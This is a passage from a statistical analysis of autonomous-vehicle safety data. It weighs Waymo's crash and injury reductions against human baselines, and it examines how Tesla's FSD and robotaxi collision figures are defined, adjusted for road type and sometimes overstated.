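The injury comparison has much less random error, with about 183 Waymo crashes against 1,024 expected at the human baseline rate. The Poisson interval for the 82% reduction is about 79% to 85%. But the human baseline includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to police. Without it, the baseline falls from 3.77 to 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction falls to 74%, with an interval of about 70% to 77%.

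The two intervals don't overlap. A Poisson interval accounts for chance variation in the number of crashes but not for a wrong baseline, and Waymo acknowledges that it has no straightforward way to put an interval around the baseline correction. Without the correction, Waymo's advantage in Los Angeles would fall from 65% to 49%. In a September post, Waymo (2026) put the total number of injury crashes prevented at 841, whereas the uncorrected baseline gives about 513.

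The true reduction is probably above 74%, since police miss some injury crashes. The airbag comparison is also reassuring because it shows an 82% reduction without such a correction, with an interval of about 77% to 85%.

### Results by type of crash

The next table compares the number of crashes expected from human drivers with Waymo's number. A dash means Waymo doesn't list that figure separately, so the columns don't add up to the totals.

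| Type of crash | Any injury: expected / Waymo | Any airbag: expected / Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 / 15 (−96%) | 241 / 12 (−95%) |
| Front-to-rear | 169 / 88 (−48%) | 57 / 34 (−41%) |
| Pedestrian | 93 / 7 (−93%) | – |
| Single vehicle | 72 / 2 (−97%) | 54 / 0 (−100%) |
| Lateral, such as a sideswipe | 68 / 12 (−82%) | 23 / 3 (−87%) |
| Cyclist | 65 / 9 (−86%) | – |
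| Secondary, following an earlier collision | 55 / 23 (−59%) | 30 / 19 (not significant) |
| Motorcycle | 43 / 8 (−82%) | – |
| Head-on | – | 13 / 9 (not significant) |

Intersections account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo says it has prevented. Its cars have had 15 injury crashes at intersections against 404 expected, a 96% reduction, with an interval of about 94% to 98%. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found the same reduction earlier, over 56.7 million miles, with a wider interval of 87% to 99%, in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers. They found no type of crash that was significantly more common among Waymo's cars.

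Front-to-rear crashes show a much smaller improvement. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the 48% reduction would be about 23%, with an interval from 6% to 39%. An automated car can avoid hitting the car ahead, but it has less control over being hit from behind. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full paper behind the IIHS results, separates the two cases. In two-vehicle crashes that a person would have reported to police, Waymo's cars hit another car from behind 91% less often per mile than human drivers did. Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes zero.

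*Where ADS Crashes Differ* found the same pattern across all driverless operators. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other vehicles struck automated cars about eight times as often as automated cars struck other vehicles. For human drivers, striking and being struck are equally common because nearly every such crash involves a human driver in both vehicles.

Automated cars might contribute to some of these crashes by braking abruptly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds no sign of this, because the automated cars were not stopped more often than usual when another driver hit them. That is weak evidence, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may still be moving when it is hit. The 40% reduction is uncertain, but it is better evidence against abrupt braking as a cause.

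### Who did the analysis

In the January 2026 Bloomberg article *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, the transport writer David Zipper gathers the main objections to Waymo's figures. He quotes Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, who had not seen an unbiased analysis and said, "We don't have the raw data." Liu would also like designed experiments that control for weather and road conditions.

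Waymo publishes a list of its crashes, along with its own miles and the human crashes in each map cell. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a reply to Zipper, quotes the journalist Timothy Lee, whose publication regularly checks Waymo's crash classifications and has found occasional errors. Lee could think of nothing obvious that Waymo was withholding from these statistics, but he agreed that outside analysis would be more credible.

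Six months later, IIHS reported a 68% reduction in police-reportable crashes, with an uncertainty interval from 60% to 75%. Injury crashes fell by 81%, based on 14 crashes. It is unknown whether anyone was hurt in another seven crashes, but if all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would still be about 72%.

The human baselines in the two analyses can differ widely. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, did not correct for unreported crashes and did not give extra weight to the districts where Waymo drives. Even against this much lower baseline, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in the city, so it is hard to attribute all of its advantage to a high human baseline.

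One weakness of the IIHS study is that it relied on judgements of which crashes a person would have reported. To check these, the researchers looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal reports, and found them for 16% of the crashes they had rejected, 42% of those they had marked "maybe" and 68% of those they had accepted. Because they had rejected 577 crashes, these percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement in total, more than the 159 they counted, although they concluded that their count was, if anything, too high. If Waymo's driverless crashes were undercounted to the same degree, the reduction would be about 64% instead of 68%.

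The study also relied on Waymo's mileage and on descriptions that the operators write themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found a discrepancy between a language model's reading of the descriptions and the structured data on contact points. The structured data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model agreed in only seven. Counts of injuries and airbag deployments are less exposed to this problem because companies report them in separate fields.

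### Slow roads and freeways

Liu also objected that comparing Waymo with ordinary human driving was unfair because Waymo had mostly driven on urban streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. This is a good objection to using a national average, but a weaker one to using Waymo's baseline, which excludes freeways and covers the same parts of the same cities.

Some mismatch between Waymo's driving and the human baseline probably remains. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or below, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and none of Waymo's happened on roads with limits above 45 mph. Nobody has mileage by speed limit for both groups, so we can't tell how much the mismatch affects the crash rates. It could affect the comparison of deaths more than that of minor injuries, because faster impacts are more often fatal.

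The published comparison provides no evidence about freeways. Waymo has begun driving on them but considers its mileage there too small for a comparison with the freeway baselines of Scanlon and colleagues.

### Changing software

Waymo's totals combine data from many versions of its software. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad update could make the cars dangerous overnight. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, another academic critic, suggested that a faulty update might be responsible.

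Waymo replies that it tests each major update before release, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data makes every result less certain. The last point matters less as the fleet grows. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* puts Waymo's mileage at 170.7 million through December 2025, so the cars drove about 100 million miles in the following six months. Waymo's earlier update, at around 170 million miles, reported a 92% reduction in serious crashes. Both that figure and the current 95% are consistent with a total of three serious crashes, which suggests that Waymo recorded no new ones in the first half of 2026.

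Human drivers would have had about 21 serious crashes over those 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Waymo's reduction in that period alone was at least 86%. That estimate could change if late police reports reveal a serious injury, but it indicates that the good result doesn't come from old software versions.

Waymo could therefore restart its count of miles and crashes fairly often. A new software version as dangerous as human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes in 4 million miles, compared with about three for the current version. If the whole fleet ran the new version, Waymo would see the difference within a week or two. Outsiders can't do this calculation because Waymo doesn't publish mileage by software version. A crash rate would not have revealed the school-bus problem unless a car had hit someone.

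### Empty cars and remote staff

Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without passengers, according to Zipper. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars were empty. Nobody was hurt in 81% of the crashes involving empty Waymo cars, compared with 55% of those in which the Waymo had passengers.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that 28% of the more severe driverless crashes involved an injury, compared with 44% when the automated car had someone in it and 66% for human-driven cars. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap between 28% and 66%. If every Waymo crash had been as likely to cause injury as those with passengers, Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.04 per million miles. That is still 72% below the human baseline, or 59% below it without the correction for unreported crashes. This adjustment is rough because occupied trips may also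 follow different routes from empty ones, but the result is consistent with the similar reduction in airbag crashes.

Putting fewer people at risk is a real benefit, as Teoh and colleagues point out, unless robotaxis add to traffic. Zipper argues that they will, and that deaths per person matter more than deaths per mile. Waymo answers that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out its safety benefit, which it considers unrealistic. Its own figures support a stronger reply. With 80% fewer crashes per mile, robotaxis would have to drive five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced to cancel out the benefit. The comparison is less favourable to robotaxis if many passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or train.

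Critics also want to know how much Waymo's remote staff contribute. Waymo cites an audit by the testing company TÜV SÜD, which found that its remote assistance follows industry practice, but the audit doesn't show how often the cars need help. The crash rate describes the service as it runs, with its remote staff, so the missing figure doesn't make it wrong. But the rate may not apply to a larger fleet with fewer assistants per car.

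### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

For a long time, the best-known argument about robotaxi statistics was that nobody could ever drive enough test miles. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The rule of three gives the distance that a fleet would have to cover without a single death to show that its rate was no higher:

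**3 ÷ 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles ≈ 275 million miles**

A fleet that does have fatal crashes needs to go much further. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances for three tasks:

| Task, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
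| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. Waymo now drives as far in six weeks as that hypothetical fleet would in a year. It has passed every distance in the table for injuries and crashes, and it probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026. At 4 million miles a week, it would need more than 50 years to reach 11 billion.

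*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND study and similar ones for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the figure of 11 billion miles, because a fleet would have about 99 deaths over that distance, but it matters a lot for larger improvements. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths, the RAND formula gives about 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million. Kalra and Paddock themselves recommend the approximation only for more than 30 events.

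### Waymo's fatal crashes

Waymo can't use the zero-death calculation because its cars had been in two fatal crashes by September 2025. In one, a speeding driver ran into a line of cars at a traffic light, including a stopped Waymo, and killed a person in another car. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then hit and killed the rider.

Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who considers miles per death the most accurate measure of safety. Waymo had driven 127 million miles at the time, and two people had died in crashes involving its vehicles. That is one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million. The Argument objects that this compares a vehicle-level rate for Waymo with deaths per mile for everyone else. It calculates that the average human-driven vehicle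 is involved in a fatal crash every 56 million miles. Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles in the crash, which assigns Waymo 0.47 deaths, or one per 270 million miles. Depending on the method, the same two crashes give Waymo a fatality rate somewhat higher than that of human drivers, slightly lower, or less than a third as high.

None of these figures supports a strong conclusion. The IIHS data contain 4,895 involvements of human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's count of three serious or worse crashes should include the two fatal ones, so it had two or three fatal crashes. If it had two, the Poisson interval runs from 96% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers to 20% more.

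The Argument infers from the large drop in serious injuries that deaths will probably turn out to be lower too. That is reasonable, but the size of the drop may differ. If Waymo had cut fatal crashes by 95%, as it has for serious crashes overall, there would have been only about a 4% chance of two or more fatal crashes by now, and there have been two. Another driver caused the fatal impact in both, and a robotaxi waiting at a light can do little to avoid being hit by a speeding car.

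A smaller reduction in fatal crashes takes more miles to demonstrate. Against the rough IIHS baseline, a fleet with 80% fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would need about 285 million miles for a good chance of demonstrating an improvement, and one with 50% fewer would need about 880 million. Koopman estimates that Waymo will need around 2 billion miles. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agrees that the company doesn't yet have enough miles, and Waymo plans to publish deaths separately when it does.

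### What other operators publish

No other driverless operator publishes the mileage needed to repeat these calculations. In the IIHS study, Cruise had 50 police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 and Zoox had 10, including crashes under supervision. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that there was not enough data on Zoox's and Tesla's robotaxi services to draw any conclusion.

Whether Cruise's driverless cars crashed more or less often than human drivers depends on their mileage, which is missing. Of Cruise's 50 crashes, 41 happened in driverless operation, mostly in San Francisco. Those 41 crashes would match the human rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated for that city if the cars had driven about 17 million driverless miles. If they had driven half that distance, their crash rate would have been twice the human rate.

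Researchers can still compare the mix of crashes without mileage data. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Cruise car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 22% of its driverless crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* looked at all driverless operators together and found that the share of crashes involving a single vehicle was about a fifth to a half of the share among human drivers. The share in which one vehicle turns across another's path was also less than half that among human drivers. But one type's share may be low only because crashes of another type are numerous.

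Companies fill in the federal crash form differently, which makes it difficult even to count driverless crashes. When nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "None" as the operator type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects only the reports marked "None" from 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Tows are also a misleading measure of severity, since a robotaxi may need one after a slight impact. In 791 crashes only the automated car needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did.

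## Crash rates of driver-assistance systems under human supervision

The crash rate of a driver-assistance system measures how safely the system and its supervising driver drive together on the roads where drivers choose to switch it on. It leaves out the collisions that the driver prevented and the stretches of road that people preferred to drive themselves. The largest published record is for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 system that follows a route on highways and city streets while the driver watches. Tesla advertises that FSD has several times fewer major collisions than the average American driver. The advantage shrinks to about twofold when FSD is compared with Teslas that people drive themselves on the same classes of road.

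### What Tesla counts as a collision

Tesla defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as an explosive seat-belt tensioner, deploys in the Tesla car. In a minor collision, no such restraint deploys, but the car's velocity changes by at least 8 km/h (5 mph) within 150 milliseconds. Both definitions follow a US regulation on crash recorders. Tesla counts collisions regardless of who caused them.

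These categories don't match the ordinary meaning of the words. In the invented side impact used earlier to compare severity grades, a passenger breaks her pelvis but only the other car's airbags fire. If her car were a Tesla and no belt tensioner fired, the crash would count as "minor". Clipping a bollard would usually fall below the 5 mph threshold and not count.

A more serious gap is that Tesla's collision counts can miss crashes that kill pedestrians or cyclists. Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist barely changes a car's velocity, so unless a restraint fires, the crash counts as neither a major nor a minor collision, even if the person dies. Tesla acknowledges that the federal database of fatal crashes contains some "difficult-to-detect incidents" of this general kind. Since crashes with pedestrians and cyclists make up about a third of fatal crashes on slower urban roads, Tesla's collision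 rate can't be used as a substitute for a death rate.

Tesla attributes a collision to FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. The company says drivers need time to recognise a hazard and take over, so a crash shortly after a takeover should still count against the system. The federal order uses a 30-second window.

In late July 2026, Tesla's US figures were one major collision per 5.5 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million miles for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. For minor collisions, the figures were one per 1.6 million miles with FSD and one per 717,000 miles for the manually driven Teslas. These figures come from IT之家's *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report.

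### From eightfold to 2.4-fold

FSD had 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Tesla figures from February 2026 reported in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. The figures also allow a comparison with three groups of human drivers.

| Comparison group | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage |
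|---|---|---|
| US average, as Tesla estimates it | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Older Teslas without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Teslas driven manually with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

The eightfold figure is the product of three ratios. The older Teslas go 1.3 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle in Tesla's comparison. Teslas with active safety features go 2.6 times as far as the older ones, and Teslas using FSD go 2.4 times as far as those with active safety features. Only the last ratio compares driving with FSD to driving without it in cars with similar safety equipment.

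Part of the first ratio comes from counting different crashes. For the US average, Tesla divides the miles driven by all vehicles by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. Many cars need a tow even though no airbag deployed. The US average also counts every vehicle in such a crash, so if one car hits the back of another and only the rear car's airbags deploy, it includes both vehicles. Tesla's count for its own cars would include only one, even if both were Teslas.

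Reuters made this criticism in an investigation on 28 May 2026, and Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated it in a June letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Tesla argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match in the federal databases, because most police-reported crashes cause only property damage and the fatal-crash database is too narrow. But the senators point out that federal data have a separate category for airbag deployments. Tesla could have used that category without including the property-damage crashes it was trying to avoid.

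The older Teslas give a rough idea of how much this matters, because Tesla counts their collisions the same way as FSD's. If they crash about as often as the average American car, the mismatch inflates FSD's advantage by about 30%, but this is uncertain because their drivers may be unusual. Koopman noticed a larger gap away from highways in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, an analysis of the company's first detailed report in November 2025. There, the older Teslas went 776,000 miles between major collisions, compared with 505,000 for the average American vehicle by Tesla's figures. He suggested that Tesla owners might drive better or in safer places, or that Tesla might be missing some crashes.

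The second ratio reflects the age of the cars. Reuters, the senators and Koopman all object to comparing recent Teslas with an American fleet whose average car is more than twelve years old. A buyer choosing between two new cars learns little from knowing that both are safer than an old one. Tesla's own table allows a comparison that avoids this problem, but most of the eightfold advantage then disappears.

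Tesla estimates the US average for minor collisions by multiplying its estimate for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) gives the November report's US averages away from highways as one major collision per 505,000 miles and one minor collision per 178,000. That is 2.84 minor collisions per major one, the same ratio as in Tesla's manual fleet in 2025. The comparison therefore includes no independent evidence of how often other drivers have minor collisions, and any error in the major-collision estimate carries over to the minor-collision estimate.

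The baseline has also changed. In the first report, the US average was 698,781 miles per major collision, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), and FSD's advantage was about 7.2-fold. With that baseline, the February advantage would have been 7.6-fold instead of eightfold, so about half of the apparent improvement over those months came from a worse US average.

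Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid" one and says the comparison with the US average only reinforces it. Its executives and lobbyists have nevertheless relied on the larger numbers. In April 2026 a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish officials slides with a claimed sevenfold safety advantage and an estimate that FSD could save 32,000 lives, according to 新浪科技's *特斯拉被指夸大FSD安全数据,欧盟审批遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a second Reuters investigation. Researchers told Reuters that the estimate assumed replacing every vehicle in the United States, including freight trucks and motorcycles, with a Tesla at least seven times as safe.

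### Why the mix of roads matters

Even the 2.4-fold advantage comes from comparing different kinds of driving. Tesla's evidence dashboard for European approval allows a better comparison because it breaks down collisions and miles by road class. The table covers North America from January to October 2025. The FSD figures include only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer onboard computer, and the manual figures cover cars with active safety features. Arterials carry through traffic, urban collectors are the busier streets within a town, and local access roads are mostly residential.

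| Road class | Share of miles: FSD / manual | Major collisions per million miles: FSD / manual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% / 46% | 0.118 / 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% / 10% | 0.144 / 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% / 33% | 0.383 / 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% / 11% | 0.597 / 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% / 100% | 0.200 / 0.507 | −61% |

FSD does much more of its driving on highways, where manual drivers have less than a third as many major collisions per mile as they do on other roads. That makes the overall reduction larger than the reduction on three of the four classes of road. To correct for this, multiply each manual rate by FSD's share of miles:

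**(0.63 × 0.213) + (0.105 × 0.459) + (0.221 × 0.760) + (0.043 × 0.999) ≈ 0.39 per million miles**

At that rate, manual drivers would have had about 750 major collisions over FSD's 1.9 billion miles, compared with FSD's 382. That is a reduction of 49% instead of 61%. Allowing only for chance, the reduction could be between about 44% and 54%. Without adjusting for road type, a system with FSD's mix of roads would appear 22% safer even if it made no difference on any class of road. With the same adjustment, the reduction in minor collisions is 53%.

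Tesla's older reports on Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, did not separate crashes by road type. For the third quarter of 2025, they gave one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot and one per about 963,000 miles without it, according to Fortune (2026). Because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile, the comparison wrongly attributed much of the highways' safety to the system.

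Changes in the mix of highway and non-highway driving can also mislead people who follow one system over time. The newsletter article *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, November 2026) reports that the non-highway share in Tesla's safety reports rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the 2025 collision rates for each kind of road, that shift would raise FSD's overall collision rate by about 7% without any change in how it drives.

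Motorhead bases its verdict partly on federal reports of Tesla crashes with airbag deployments. From January to September 2026 there were 414 away from highways and 536 on them, up 186% and 160% from the same months of 2025. But FSD's mileage was also growing, from 14 million miles a day at the start of 2026 to about 29 million in late April, according to 一电快讯's *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without Autopilot's mileage and a breakdown by road type, the federal counts can't show whether Tesla's systems became more dangerous.

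In the dashboard's data, FSD's major-collision rate on urban collectors fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, a statistically significant drop. The rate fell by about as much on arterials and local roads and rose by 17% on highways, but these changes could be due to chance.

### Easier miles and different drivers

Driving conditions can differ even on the same class of road. Tesla can't control for conditions such as traffic and weather, so it describes its results as "observational associations", not estimates of what FSD causes. Koopman gives the example of sun glare. If FSD switches off when the sun blinds its cameras, the driver takes over just when driving is also most dangerous for people, and a crash more than five seconds later counts as a crash in manual driving.

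For these differences to explain the whole twofold advantage, the miles people drive with FSD would have to be half as dangerous as manual miles on the same class of road. That is a large effect compared with those found for Waymo's driving in San Francisco, where adjusting for location raised the human baseline by 38% and adjusting for time of day raised it by 7%. Several such differences could add up to a factor of two, but only if they all favoured FSD. Supervised FSD most likely has some real advantage, though it is smaller than twofold if drivers do switch the system off for the hardest stretches.

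The drivers may differ as well. Koopman calculated in November 2025 that FSD's total mileage averaged only about 2,200 miles per car able to use it. People who pay for FSD may be older, richer or more careful than other Tesla owners. The FSD group contains only Hardware 4 cars, while the manual group includes older models.

One of the dashboard's studies deals with this by limiting both groups to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had enabled FSD. It covers lane changes in October and November 2025. On highways, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million lane changes, while manual drivers had 528 in 106 million, so the rate per lane change was 99% lower with FSD.

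Such a large drop is hard to reconcile with the 52% reduction in minor collisions on highways overall. Takeovers may be part of the reason. If a driver grabs the wheel during a bad lane change and then hits something, the lane change may be counted as manual. People may also make a larger share of their lane changes in a hurry or to avoid an obstacle than FSD does. The study removes one source of bias, but a comparison of collisions per mile with FSD on and off, for the same owners on the same roads, would be more convincing.

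### European tests and European customers

Before European approval, Tesla's trained operators drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight countries without a major or minor collision "due to" its performance. The dashboard elsewhere gives the distance as 994,000 miles. Over 793,000 miles on the same classes of road, manual Tesla drivers in Europe would have had, on average, about 0.2 major and 0.6 minor collisions. They would therefore have had about a 44% chance of having no collision of either kind.

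By the rule of three, the true collision rate could be as high as about 3.8 per million miles, nearly four times the rate of those manual drivers. For major collisions alone, the upper limit is about sixteen times the manual drivers' rate. The test does rule out a very dangerous combination of system and operator, because one that averaged a collision every 100,000 miles would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of completing the test without a collision.

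The words "due to" are also a weakness because they would let Tesla leave out a collision that it blamed on another driver, whereas its American rates include crashes regardless of fault. The accompanying table lists no observed collisions of any kind, so the wording may have made no difference here, but it would matter in a larger test.

The operators also contributed to the result. On fixed routes in six European cities, Tesla scored more than 230,000 encounters with features such as junctions and crossings, and marked an encounter as failed when the operator had to intervene for safety or to prevent a traffic violation. About 2,270 encounters failed, including 7% of those with stop signs. The routes add up to roughly 14,000 miles, so there was about one failure every six miles. The tests overlap, so a single intervention can count as several failures. The routes were also deliberately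 difficult, and Tesla classed none of the failures as safety-critical. Still, Tesla achieved its record of no collisions under these conditions with a good deal of human correction.

More useful data has since come from customers in Europe, who drove 41.9 million kilometres of highway with FSD in five countries from 10 April to 26 July 2026 without a major collision. Manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 88 collisions in 429.3 million kilometres, according to the accessories seller EVANNEX. At that rate, FSD would have had 8.6 collisions.

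Tesla claimed from this that FSD was 8.5 times safer on highways, but zero collisions can't give such a ratio. The figure is close to what one collision would have given. The rule of three supports a reduction in the collision rate of at least 65%, or a nearly threefold advantage. Away from highways, FSD had 6 collisions in 23.8 million kilometres. Tesla's figure of a 2.8-fold advantage there implies that manual driving would have had about 17 over the same distance.

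Manual drivers with the same split between highways and other roads would have had about 25 collisions, compared with 6 for FSD, or about 4.2 times as many. Tesla's headline figure was 5.2 times. According to the newsletter EVwire, Tesla's figure had fallen to 4.1 times by about September, when the data covered 102 million kilometres instead of 65 million. These results are encouraging, but they are based on very few collisions and on the first few months of use, when the owners may have been unusually careful.

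### Late takeovers, lost data and deaths

Koopman and the senators argue that five seconds is too short, because a driver surprised by a dangerous situation may need longer to recover from it. Suppose FSD drifts towards a barrier, and the driver takes over, overcorrects and crashes eight seconds later. Tesla would count that as a manual collision, although the federal order would require a report if an airbag deployed. But a 30-second window also includes more unrelated crashes.

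The newer data don't resolve this criticism, but they show how large the effect would have to be to cancel FSD's advantage. With road classes matched, FSD had about 370 fewer major collisions than expected. Crashes between 5 and 30 seconds after a takeover would therefore have to be nearly as numerous as the 382 that Tesla counted. Tesla could settle the question by publishing the rate for both windows.

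Outsiders can't reliably check Tesla's crash count against the federal files. Motorhead's percentages imply that the files contain about 350 Tesla airbag crashes from January to September 2025 in which Autopilot or FSD was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. That is about as many per month as Tesla itself counts for FSD on Hardware 4 cars alone, although the federal number should be clearly higher. The discrepancy may arise because Tesla's count includes Canada and collisions in which only a belt tensioner fired. Federal reports could also be missing, and Koopman notes that NHTSA was investigating Tesla's crash reporting.

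Severe crashes can also destroy the equipment that sends Tesla its data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data, and Tesla warns that damage or poor mobile coverage may prevent it from recording some events. These missing crashes make FSD look better against the US average, which doesn't depend on a car's data link. They matter less when FSD is compared with manual driving in Tesla's own fleet, because manual crashes are missed for the same reasons, unless the two groups differ in how often a crash destroys the equipment.

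Tesla doesn't publish a separate rate for deaths. According to Koopman, Tesla's explanation is that a car's sensors can't tell whether someone has died. But Tesla has to report the deaths it knows about to NHTSA, and it could publish those. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the federal files for July 2026 contain a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems, four of them fatal.

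In the month with four fatal crashes, FSD alone probably covered about 0.9 billion miles. At the 2021 national rate, average vehicles would be in about 18 fatal crashes over that distance. The comparison is rough because the federal count may be incomplete and FSD's miles are mostly on highways in recent cars. It provides no evidence that supervised driving with FSD is deadlier than average, and it can't show how much safer FSD is than manual driving in the same cars.

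Some critics' main concern is whether Tesla's figures can be trusted. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, agreed that FSD appears on the surface to perform fairly well but had "very little faith in these numbers" because of Tesla's past deceptions, according to The Verge Today's *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. The European dashboard partly addresses this concern, because it gives counts and miles instead of only ratios, and Tesla says it spent several months auditing the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. RDW told Reuters that it doesn't base approvals on marketing or outside statistics and that it had audited the data from Tesla's tests, but it didn't say whether it had checked the American figures. Researchers still can't examine individual crashes, because Tesla redacts the narratives in its federal crash reports.

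### Tesla's robotaxis, with and without a monitor

Tesla's robotaxis use a modified version of FSD, but the federal files list them as ADS vehicles, which have much lower reporting thresholds than customers' cars. Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Crash rates should be calculated separately for the periods before and after that date.

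| | With a safety monitor | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 14 by February 2026, 19 in total | 24 through September 2026 |
| Miles | About 800,000 by February 2026 | Nearly 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles | About 17.5 | About 12 |
| Crashes with someone taken to hospital | 1 | 1 |

The 14 crashes by February 2026 and the mileage with monitors come from 一电快讯. The other crash counts and the driverless mileage come from Motorhead. The rate with monitors uses only the first 14 crashes, because there is no matching mileage for all 19. The driverless rate is lower, but chance could easily explain the difference. The 95% intervals are about 10 to 29 crashes per million miles with monitors and 8 to 18 without them. Software, streets and operating hours may also have changed between the two periods.

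一电快讯 puts the crash rate of robotaxis with monitors at about four times that of human drivers, which implies that human drivers crash about once per 230,000 miles. But the robotaxi reports include scrapes that people seldom report. The same robotaxis would look nearly four times as safe as human drivers if compared with the San Francisco ride-hail study, which found 64.9 crashes per million miles. Neither comparison uses the same threshold for counting crashes in both groups, so neither can show how the robotaxis compare with people.

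Injury crashes are easier to compare, though there are very few of them. If the hospital case is the only driverless crash with an injury, the rate is about 0.5 per million miles. Waymo's human benchmark for Austin is 3.25 per million miles, so human drivers would have had six or seven injury crashes over the same distance. The difference is barely statistically significant, since the data are compatible with a reduction as small as 14%. One or two more injury crashes, or a lower benchmark, would make it insignificant, and Tesla's driverless miles may not all resemble Waymo's in Austin.

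On an earnings call in July 2026, Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). "Notable" isn't a severity grade, and the phrase must exclude some reported collisions, because Motorhead lists three driverless crashes a month from May to July. Even if the phrase meant that nobody was hurt, human drivers who crashed at the rate in Waymo's Austin benchmark would have about a 29% chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

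Tesla's driverless crash rate seems to have fallen in August and September because mileage grew faster than crashes, though Motorhead describes the 15 crashes in those months as a surge. If Tesla had covered about 380,000 miles by July and nearly 2 million by the end of September, the rate fell from at least 16 crashes per million miles to around 10. The two mileage figures may not cover exactly the same driving, but the rise in the number of crashes isn't evidence that the cars were getting worse.

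The driverless count also includes crashes in which a remote operator was driving. Motorhead found five among Tesla's robotaxis, three of them since late January. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or couldn't proceed by itself before the operator took control. Tesla still reported its system as engaged in all five. These crashes belong in the rate for the service, since passengers face that risk, but not in a rate for the software. Motorhead found no such crashes in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

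### Other driver-assistance systems

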